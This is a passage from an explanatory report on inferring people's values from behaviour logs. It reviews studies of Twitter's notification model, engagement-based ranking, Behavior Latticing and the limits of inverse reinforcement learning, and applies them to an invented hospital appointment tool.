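- No other behaviour in the model depends on it. Milli and colleagues consider this reasonable because strong feedback is usually the last thing a user gives.
- Once someone has used it, the route they took to it adds nothing about whether they valued the item. A click on "See less often" means the same whether or not the user opened the notification first.

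The 2 percent also has to be estimated, which requires knowing how often people open notifications they don't value. The researchers estimated that rate from two sets of past notifications, one that Twitter had sent at random and one that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

Suppose people opened 4 percent of randomly selected notifications and 10 percent of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm (invented figures), and that they valued half of the chosen ones. If they valued none of the random ones, they open 4 percent of what they don't value, and must open 16 percent of what they do value to average 10 percent across the chosen set. But if they valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same figures would mean that they open 20 percent of what they value and nothing else. Milli and colleagues call this step heuristic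 and advise care. Twitter built the algorithm to attract clicks, so the notifications it chose might get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

### Testing the model without engagement figures

Papers on recommender systems usually report engagement, such as whether people clicked more. The Twitter researchers refused to do this because they started from the view that people reply in anger and watch videos out of temptation. A rise in engagement therefore couldn't show that the researchers had measured something other than engagement.

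They turned instead to the standards for psychological and educational tests, which list five kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. For the hospital, these would lead to questions such as:

- Content: can accepting, refusing and ignoring express everything that matters about an offer?
- Thought processes: do patients who accept quickly do so for the reason the team assumes?
- Internal structure: do the behaviours relate to value, and to one another, as expected?
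- Other measures: do the scores match what patients say in a survey?
- Consequences: do complaints rise after the tool starts using the scores?

The Twitter study tested only internal structure. The researchers expected every behaviour except opting out of notifications to raise the probability of value above its starting point of 0.5, and expected some behaviours, such as a like, to raise it more than a click. Their first model treated all behaviours as independent once value is known. It failed badly, with most of its probabilities coming out negative.

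A second model recognised that users have to open a notification before they can reply to it, but most behaviours still lowered the probability. The researchers found the cause in the data. People were more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they had to look at it before they could judge it. The model had taken the extra clicks as a sign that people don't value what they open. Adding a link from opening and clicking to the anchor fixed this:

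| Behaviour | Probability of value without the link | Probability of value with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Staying active in the app afterwards | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
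| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Liking | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Sharing | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The final model also learned from combinations of behaviours. Staying active in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through the notification (0.906), and weaker evidence if the user was already in the app (0.641). Adding up fixed weights for each behaviour couldn't capture this difference. The team could also refit the model as habits changed. For example, watching a video presumably meant less once Twitter began to play videos automatically.

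Most of the ordering is believable, but the researchers corrected the model until it met their expectations and then counted the match as evidence. They had a good independent reason for the correction, so the test isn't circular, but it is weak. Some of the results are also odd. Lingering on a tweet for 20 seconds ranks above liking it, and quoting a tweet counts as certain proof that the user values it, even though people often quote tweets to mock them. If an angry user replies to a tweet or stares at it without clicking "See less often", the model cannot detect that she didn't value it.

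The inferred values therefore depend heavily on the choice of anchor. The researchers rejected likes because people use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" may have similar problems, since someone could value notifications and still want fewer of them. If the hospital added a button labelled "Don't send me offers like this", a patient might press it because her husband reads her phone. The model would infer that she doesn't value early appointments, and would lower its estimate for patients who behave like her.

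### From screenshots to motivations

A Twitter-style model estimates whether people value an item, but not why. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to infer the motivations behind what people do on their computers. They cite the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, who argue that algorithms should infer people's state of mind but instead model their behaviour.

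The method works in layers:

1. Software takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a model transcribes them and summarises the person's actions.
2. A model turns these into observations, such as "Amy asked for a rewrite, then called it too pretentious".
3. A second model groups each day's observations and writes "insights", which are statements about motivation with the supporting evidence attached.
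4. The model repeats the process on the daily insights to find those that recur, conflict, or apply only in certain settings.

The method is compared to a lattice because one observation can support several insights. Ordinary clustering groups observations by subject, so it put everything about a naval festival together. The lattice instead linked three things Amy did on different pages under the theme that she relied on AI while studying overreliance on it. She asked a chatbot whether her results made sense, wrote about the dangers of relying too much on AI, and had another chatbot turn her notes into prose.

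To test the insights, Zhao and colleagues had nine people, nearly all graduate students in computer science, record their screens for at least four days. Each person then rated statements from the lattice and from General User Models, an existing system that infers facts and preferences from the same kind of data. A typical statement from the existing system was that one participant uses a particular timer website. The lattice's statement about the same participant was that his productivity tools show he intends to work but don't always direct what he does.

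Participants rated the insights 1.17 for depth on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.37 for the other statements. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the others 1.72. The researchers conclude that the insights were deeper without being less accurate, because their main test found no significant difference in accuracy. A second test did find one (p = 0.04), so the insights were probably somewhat less accurate.

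The ratings may also overstate how good the lattice's insights are. A statement had "depth" if participants agreed that it reveals "who I am, not just what I do", and a statement about a timer could almost never meet that definition. No participant rated insights the model had written about someone else. In the study of the chatbot Day, people gave fairly good ratings even to answers based on random values, so some of these insights might have fit any busy graduate student.

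Another twelve students tested an AI agent that used the insights to suggest help with their work. For someone writing a report, it suggested dividing the task into small steps with breaks, while an agent given information only about the task suggested an outline. Participants thought the first kind of suggestion addressed their underlying needs better (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and found both kinds equally useful for the task. This suggests that information about a person's motivations helps, but it doesn't show that a lattice is a better way to get that information than a short conversation.

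The designers wrote their assumptions into the system's prompts in plain English, so they are easy to find. In one prompt, they state that insights often grow from contradictions and request at least three insights from each set of observations. In another, they instruct the model not to lose any unique insights when it combines several days. With these instructions, the model will look for inner conflict even on an ordinary day and keep what it finds. One participant called some insights "dramatized". Another read that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He accepted that the two compete for his time but did not think this was a problem.

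Many of the insights are about habits, such as putting off difficult tasks or measuring oneself by other people's salaries. These habits may well explain a user's behaviour, but the user might strongly object to seeing them listed as their values.

The participants had agreed to the recording, could pause it at any time, and used software that discarded images containing sensitive web addresses. The prompt for transcribing screenshots mentions the user's explicit consent to include any names and emails, but not the friends and colleagues who wrote those emails. In VSD terms, they are indirect stakeholders. A hospital that recorded its clerks' screens would similarly capture patients' records.

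The hospital could run the later steps on its log of offers without recording any screens. But the participants' computers supplied days of detailed activity, while the log might show only that the woman who looks after her brother refused four early slots. If the prompt still required three insights, the model might write that she avoids treatment when it is close, and cite all four refusals as evidence.

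## What behaviour logs cannot show about values

The woman's four refusals all fit the insight that she avoids treatment when it is close. They also fit the true explanation, that she won't leave her brother with a stranger, and they would fit a fear of hospitals or the lack of an early bus. More refusals wouldn't help the hospital choose between these explanations, because each predicts more refusals.

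### Values, mistakes and constraints

What people do depends on what they want, what they are able to do, and how well they turn their wants into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wants from her way of choosing. The paper represents wants as a reward, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and the way of choosing as a "planner" that turns a reward into behaviour. Some planner can connect any reward to any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

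The woman's refusals fit all of these pairs:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To look after her brother in the mornings | Sensibly |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit of refusing early slots |
| To refuse early slots, for the sake of refusing | Sensibly |
| To get away from her brother in the mornings | By always doing the opposite of what she wants |

Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well apart from random slips, but many mistakes are systematic. If a patient ignores every message because he thinks the hospital's texts are a scam, such a method will count his silence as a preference for waiting.

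More data doesn't solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any log contains. A wrong guess can also cause a large loss. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, the loss would be half the largest possible under at least one possible reward.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. This measure favours the absurd explanations. Any program that fully explains the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the fixed-habit explanation contains almost nothing else. The explanation that she wants to get away from her brother is only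 a pair of minus signs longer than the sensible one, so we can't use simplicity to tell a value from its opposite.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this from the variety of human biases and from people's disagreements about what is rational, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest program.

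People still manage to guess one another's wishes every day, and often agree about them. They must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not having a good time. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes when the two conflict. Designers can't get these assumptions from observation, but once they add them, observation becomes informative again. The designers of the Twitter notification model, for example, had to assume what a click on "See less often" meant.

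Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help identify their values. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money. Or she may want to lose to Bob in order to seduce him, and believe from his confident play that his hand is even better than hers. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If an observer could see that she had worked out the odds from her cards, money would be the better guess about her motive. If she had considered only Bob's manner, seduction would be the better guess. An interviewer who asks a patient "Why?" seeks the same kind of evidence.

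### One question about transport

Suppose patients refuse 80 percent of early slots (all the figures in this example are invented). The team thinks there are two equally likely explanations: patients prefer later slots, or they have no transport early in the morning. Both predict that patients will refuse 80 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two predictions for each offer in the log:

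odds = 1 × (0.8 / 0.8)^refusals × (0.2 / 0.2)^acceptances = 1

The odds stay at 50/50 no matter how many offers there are. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that builds on the impossibility result, makes the same point about scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability. Someone who only wants predictions can use either theory. But the hospital has to act, and it would move appointments to the afternoon under one explanation and book taxis under the other.

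The team could instead ask a patient whether she would take an early slot if the hospital arranged transport. Suppose 90 percent of patients would say yes if transport is the problem, and 10 percent would say yes if they simply prefer later slots. If she says yes, the odds become 90/10 in favour of transport, a shift that ten million refusals couldn't produce. If a second patient independently says yes, the probability that transport is the problem rises to about 99 percent.

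The answer is less informative if patients say yes to be polite. If 60 percent of those who prefer later slots would also say that transport would change their minds, one yes moves the odds only to 60/40. In a real hospital, each explanation is probably true of some patients, so the team would need to ask each patient rather than choose one explanation for everyone.

The hospital could also test the explanations by offering lifts to a random half of its patients. If transport is the problem, those patients will accept more early slots than the rest. This works because the explanations predict different responses to a lift. The absurd explanations in the table predict the same behaviour as the sensible one in every situation, including what the woman would tell an interviewer, so asking people doesn't strictly escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result. It does replace the assumption that every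 refusal is a preference with the much more plausible assumption that people mostly mean what they say about their reasons.

### Impulse and considered judgement

Someone with the means, the time and all the facts can still choose something she wouldn't choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

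Their model applies this to a person scrolling through an online feed. The person has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
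- W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing;
- q, the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more;
- p, the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. During the first, system 2 is interested and gains v − W from each item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but the person can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding up the phases gives:

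items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and it stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. With v = 3 and W = 1 (invented numbers), the model gives:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
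| Extremely moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two of these designs each lead people to view five items per visit, so logs would show the same average visit length for both, even though one gives people a benefit of 1 and the other a benefit of 10. If a platform kept making its content harder to stop viewing, engagement would rise steadily until users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

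If the more moreish items are also more valuable, the benefit can rise for a while before it falls. Engagement can also mislead when people aren't acting on impulse, because some content takes longer to give them what they came for. A series of instructional videos may hold someone's attention for an hour when one short video would have answered the question.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy. The harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, so better motives wouldn't prevent it. A well-meaning hospital could make a similar mistake, even though patients don't accept appointments compulsively. A message with a ten-minute countdown might get quick acceptances from patients who would have refused after checking with their families, and the tool would look more popular in the log.

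### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

The two-systems model contains no data about real users. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a ranking algorithm that learns from engagement gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

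The table gives the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility in political tweets towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
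| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. So the algorithm held people's attention with political tweets they liked less than the ones they would have seen without it. Across all subjects, though, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted from political tweets and a weak but usable one overall, so a team shouldn't assume it fails equally on every subject.

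In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, hostile tweets became much rarer without this shift towards the reader's own side. This fix required a judgement about what is good for society, which the researchers had not obtained from the clicks or the ratings.

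The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit captured each timeline at a single moment. In a newer two-month experiment, researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking very frequent posters lower (Northwestern University, 2026). They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform just as much. Without the surveys, the researchers would have had to guess how much people enjoyed the platform from how much they used it.

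### Designing a news feed from stated values

Wanting to see a particular tweet is only a preference. To get closer to values, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia had 20 young American adults design a news feed (*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 2026).

Participants first scrolled through eight posts for one minute and reacted as they would on social media. Then they saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but they hadn't engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

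The researchers excluded people who showed no gap between coins and engagement, so we can't use the 20 participants to estimate how common the gap is. Judging by the recruitment figures, 34 of the 38 people who reached this stage showed one. But a large gap isn't surprising under the study's conditions. A gap meant engaging with a kind of low-quality post that received one coin or none, and ten coins across eight posts average only 1.25 each. The instructions also told participants to engage instinctively in the first task.

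In the interviews that followed, each participant chose one of three imaginary people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), described the values that should guide that person's feed, and then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy and nine mentioned informative content, while only five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds put reliable sources near the top and were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were.

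Participants had to weigh their values against each other. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. Another accepted some entertainment but not "throwing insults back and forth". A click on the post would not have revealed either of these value tensions.

Stated values didn't always produce a feed different from the engagement ranking, and four participants built something close to it. Two of them had decided to think like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so their rankings alone would have wrongly suggested that they valued controversy.

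### Options and people missing from the log

People can choose only from what a system offers them. Milli and colleagues note that their participants might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents, but few such tweets may have been among the twenty they were shown. An engagement algorithm had picked about half of those twenty. At the hospital, the woman who looks after her brother might happily take an evening phone appointment, but no analysis of the tool's log will show this if the tool offers only morning and afternoon slots at the clinic.

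Logs also lose people. In the two-systems model, users who quit stop producing data at exactly the point where the platform has failed them. Suppose the hospital starts sending more insistent messages (all figures are invented):

| | Patients receiving offers | Acceptances | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| After | 700 | 350 | 50% |

The acceptance rate has risen by ten points because 300 annoyed patients have opted out. Anyone looking only at the remaining patients would think people liked the new messages. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how many people use a system as well as how much each person uses it. Doing so here would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't explain why the 300 left or help with patients who never had a phone.

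Some values don't show up in any single choice. Participants in the news-feed study cared about balance, and one put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Balance is a property of the whole feed, so a system that learns from reactions to one post at a time can't learn that someone wants it. Kim and colleagues conclude that systems should let people judge the whole feed.

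Fairness at the hospital raises the same problem. A patient may strongly believe that free slots should go to the sickest people. When the tool offers her one, she can accept, refuse or ignore it, but she doesn't know who is next in line, and refusing won't necessarily help anyone sicker. So she accepts, as would a patient who thinks only of himself. Inferring from her acceptance that she doesn't care about fairness would repeat the mistake of the chatbot study, where the model treated silence about a subject as indifference to it.

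### Systems that change the behaviour they learn from

A system that acts on what it has learned also affects what it will learn next. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and learns only whether the user watched to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is:

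e^(−(distance from preferences)² − (distance from weaknesses)²)

A user may finish a video that matches her preferences poorly if it matches her weaknesses. A recommender that started with no information got users to finish less than 40 percent of its videos, and it improved with practice. One that had information about both their preferences and their weaknesses reached about 77 percent, while one that always recommended the video the user would like best reached about 46 percent.

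The researchers also scored how much users gained from watching, with zero as the value of doing something else. Users scored −2.4 with the recommender that had full information and maximised completed videos, and about +3 with the one that chose what they would like best. A recommender that started with information only about users' preferences served them less and less well over time, because it learned their weaknesses from their behaviour. All these numbers depend on how the researchers set up the simulation, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how strong it is on a real platform.

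Gorman and Armstrong also cite an experiment on real clicks that found "negative engagement", in which people sometimes clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. If an algorithm treats those clicks as a sign of interest, it will make information harder to find, which will produce more clicks and seem to confirm that it was right. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar loop in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product.

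An algorithm can also influence the baseline it is compared with. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with recent tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow. But people tend to follow accounts they have seen in their timelines, so the algorithm had probably influenced those choices too. It may also have led authors to write angrier tweets, which would then appear in both timelines. In either case, the audit could understate the algorithm's long-term effect. On the other hand, the researchers cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant change in users' hostility to political opponents after up to three months, so the changes people felt after reading individual tweets may not last. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) presents a theoretical model of the feedback loop between ranking algorithms and users, and uses it to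 examine misinformation and polarisation.

In the hospital, the loop could be very short. Suppose the woman had already refused four early slots when the hospital introduced the rule that two refusals are enough to stop them. The tool would then stop offering her early slots, even after her sister came to stay and she could easily manage eight o'clock. Her record would show no accepted early slots for as long as the rule lasted, and an analyst might read a year of this as a firm preference. The hospital could break the loop by occasionally offering her an early slot anyway. It could also ask her every few months whether her situation has changed, which would be kinder than testing her with appointments she may have to refuse.

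### When actions correct words

Stated values can also be inaccurate, because people often describe the person they would like to be, as some did in the chatbot study. Kim and colleagues worried that participants would give respectable answers, so they had them design a feed for somebody else. That reduces the pressure to look good, but it may tempt participants to prescribe, since most people find it easier to put a long science article at the top of a stranger's feed than to read one after work.

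This may explain why the two studies disagree about political balance. Participants designing a feed for an imaginary person included about as much political variety as the engagement ranking did, while Twitter users rating tweets for themselves preferred their own political side. Variety sounds obviously good when people are designing an ideal feed, and it may be a sincere value that they find hard to live by. The studies also used different samples and materials, so comparing them can't establish why their results differ.

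Some people also have no settled view to report. Participants in the news-feed study pointed out that many users lack strong preferences about their feeds, or have preferences that change from day to day. A survey that forces these people to answer will record a preference that didn't exist before the question.

According to Gorman and Armstrong, Netflix began with customers' ratings of films but found engagement, and later whether customers stayed, more useful for its business. This is decent evidence that behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do, but not that it is a better guide to values, because Netflix was trying to keep subscribers.

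Kleinberg and colleagues may also trust reflection too much. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption. Someone who regrets an evening of comedy videos may have wasted her time, or may have enjoyed a rest she thinks she should be ashamed of.

Actions are especially useful for correcting words when the actions involve a sacrifice. Suppose a patient tells the hospital that he can come at a day's notice but then refuses nine out of ten such offers (invented figures). The hospital should stop relying on his statement when it fills slots, and ask him what keeps getting in the way. Actions can also show that someone cares more than their words would suggest, as the woman's refusals do. Anyone can give "caring for family" six out of six on a questionnaire, but she has four times turned down treatment she needs for her brother's sake. Once the hospital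 knows her reason, the log is better evidence of how much he matters to her than any rating would be.

### When a log is good evidence

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible under two conditions: little of the content is moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value per item. If p never exceeds a, and the average value stays within b of some typical value v₀, then users lose at most:

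2b × (items per visit under the best design) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

In an invented example, v₀ = 3, b = 0.1 and the best design has two items per visit. If a is 0.05, users lose at most about 0.56 out of a possible benefit of around 4. If a is 0.5, the limit rises to 3.5, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

A platform can't observe p directly, but it can look for signs of it. One test is to insert a suggested break. People who were only hooked are more likely to leave than people who are still interested, so many departures right after a break suggest moreish content. Another test is to turn on autoplay and see which kinds of video gain the most viewing time. A platform can also ask a sample of users how long they meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. The hospital could adapt the first test by messaging patients an hour after they accept a slot to say they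 can still give it back without losing their place. If many do, their quick acceptances were weaker evidence of what they wanted than they seemed.

The hospital also has to rule out constraints, missing options and feedback. Its log would be good evidence of which appointment times patients prefer if they had several realistic slots, had transport to all of them, knew that refusing carried no penalty, and had time to think. The tool would also need to vary its offers instead of repeating what each patient had accepted before, and the team would need to count everyone who had opted out. Under those conditions, a patient who picks the afternoon eight times out of ten almost certainly prefers afternoons, but the hospital would still have to ask her what she does with her mornings to find out why.

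## Having people check the inferred values

Someone should check an inference such as "She avoids treatment when it is close" before the tool uses it. The check needs more than one reviewer, because judging the evidence, knowing whether the inference is true and deciding what to do about it require different people.

### Who can check what

An analyst can check whether the evidence supports the inference without knowing the patient, but she needs the log and an understanding of how the tool works. For the woman who looks after her brother, the analyst would find that she refused four slots, all at eight in the morning, and was offered no other times. That record fits other explanations equally well, so the analyst should reject the inference as unsupported.

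Only patients can say whether an inferred value is true of them, because even a well-supported inference can be false. A man who has refused every early appointment and accepted every afternoon one has given the hospital good evidence that he prefers afternoons, but he may have been working nights until last week. A model's guess that a woman looks after a relative, based only on her age, could also happen to be right.

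Someone accountable for the tool, such as the manager of outpatient bookings, has to decide whether to act on the inference. Suppose the woman confirms that she puts her brother before her own treatment. The hospital could offer her later slots, or it could move her down the list because she is likely to refuse. As Manders-Huits's objection implies, knowing that the inference is accurate doesn't settle which response is right. She should have a say in how the hospital uses information about her, but she can't decide for the patients behind her in the queue.

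Teams can easily confuse asking people whether an inferred value is right with asking their permission to act on it. If a hospital form asks a patient "Is this right?" and ticking "yes" changes her place in the queue, the hospital has treated her confirmation as permission.

### A review procedure

A team can review an inference in six steps:

1. Write the inference as a claim that could turn out to be false, with the evidence and at least one rival explanation beside it. "Family-oriented" is too vague to check.
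2. Ask the person an open question and write down her answer before showing her the claim. Otherwise she may come to doubt herself, as a participant in the chatbot study did when he read the model's explanation.
3. Let reviewers answer "no evidence", so that they don't have to approve or reject a claim that the records can't settle.
4. Sample inferences from every group that the tool might treat differently, including the small groups.
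5. Record disagreements along with each side's reasons. If the analyst finds the evidence strong and the patient says the claim is false, there may be a fault in the log.
6. Set a date to review the claim again, because people's circumstances change.

For the woman in the example, the finished record might look like this (all details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | She refuses appointments because she is avoiding treatment |
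| Evidence | Four refusals, all of slots at 8 a.m. |
| Rival explanations | She has a duty at home in the mornings; she has no transport before nine |
| Analyst's finding | No evidence for the claim over its rivals |
| Her answer, before seeing the claim | "I get my brother ready. I could come any day after eleven." |
| Her response to the claim | False |
| Decision | Offer slots after 11 a.m. and keep her place in the queue (bookings manager) |
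| Next review | In six months, or when she reports a change |

If she had only ticked "false" for the claim and given no open answer, the hospital would know that the model was wrong but not when to offer her an appointment.

### Comparing choices with stated reasons

The hospital can't talk with every patient, so it needs a way to pick out the records most likely to be wrong. A record may be wrong if what someone chose conflicts with the reason she gave. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) looked for such conflicts in a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In spring 2020, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving the outcome to the market. They could also write a reason for each policy they gave points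 to, and 876 wrote at least one.

Four annotators had labelled the 3,229 reasons with values. Liscio and colleagues used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy mentioned it. To infer a person's priorities from choices alone, they scored each value by adding up the points the person had given to the policies it was relevant to.

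This worked badly. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it came first or joint first whatever people chose. All five values were relevant to the two most popular policies, so anyone who split their points between those two got a five-way tie.

The researchers' combined method uses people's reasons to correct the scores. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to energy storage and 40 to leaving things to the market, and the only reason she writes is that storage would protect the landscape (an invented case). Her points put cost-effectiveness above the landscape, but she mentioned only the landscape. The method therefore stops counting cost-effectiveness as relevant to storage in her case and recalculates:

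| Value | Score from points alone | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |
| Leadership | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 40 | 40 |

Nature and self-determination now tie for first place. Because she mentioned nature and not self-determination, the method puts nature first.

Liscio and colleagues justify this with an idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced her choice, it should appear in her explanation. But she may have thought the cost was too obvious to mention. Like the model in the chatbot study, this method can wrongly infer that people don't care about something because they didn't mention it.

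To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They answered "I do not know" in 281 of 1,047 judgements. When both gave a definite judgement on the same pair, they agreed in only 122 of 269 cases (45 percent). In those 122 cases, the combined method matched their shared judgement 2.64 times as often as the method that used points alone.

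Using only the residents' written reasons worked almost as well as the combined method, so most of the gain probably came from those reasons. The evaluators had read the same reasons, which gave any method that relied on them an advantage. The residents never saw the results. The study therefore shows that the method's results often match an informed outsider's reading of a survey response, but not that they describe the resident correctly.

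### Choosing whom to question

A participant's choices can conflict with her reasons because the language model misread the reasons, or because she really did choose something at odds with what she says matters to her. Liscio and colleagues propose asking participants whether the model has labelled their reasons correctly. They rank each participant's values once from points and once from reasons, start with the people whose two rankings differ most, and use the corrections to train the model.

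The survey had finished, so the researchers simulated the conversations, using the annotators' labels as the participants' answers. They trained the model on the reasons of 10 percent of the participants, then added 39 people each round. For comparison, they tried choosing people at random and choosing the reasons whose labels the model was least certain about.

The questioning strategy did no better than either alternative. All three improved the model at about the same rate and brought it close to its best performance after it had learned from roughly 30 percent of the reasons.

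The strategy also tended to select people who had written very little. If someone gives one reason that mentions one value, the other four values tie in the ranking based on reasons, and that ranking will differ greatly from the one based on points. A large difference can therefore mean that a person wrote little, not that she contradicted herself. The hospital should separate these cases. It could ask patients with missing reasons an open question, and ask patients with conflicting answers about the conflict.

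The comparison also measured only how quickly the model improved across all participants. Even if random questions train a model equally well, a patient whose record contains a contradiction still benefits from being asked about it.

### Inspecting a model of one's own choices

People may find it easier to check a ranking of their values if they can see what decisions it would lead to. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people do this at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, and the researchers spent a year building one with donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff.

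Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers. Fifteen people also wrote a scoring rule by deciding how many points each factor should earn. Many then made another 50 to 100 comparisons, because writing the rule had changed or clarified their views.

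Participants answered 50 new comparisons and examined both models, which were labeled "Model X" and "Model Y". A researcher explained graphs of how each model scored the factors and reported how often each model matched the participant's new answers. The researcher also went through every case where the models gave different answers from each other or from the participant. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing the one that represented them better.

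Ten of the 15 chose the model trained on their comparisons, and five chose their own rules. Accuracy mattered to them, but it didn't always decide the choice. One man chose his own rules, which matched 76 percent of his answers, over a trained model that matched 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and trusted his principles more than his case-by-case answers. Some others found that the trained model had learned a rule they disagreed with, such as giving more and more weight to larger organisations. A hospital that checked only how well a model predicted patients' choices would miss this kind of objection.

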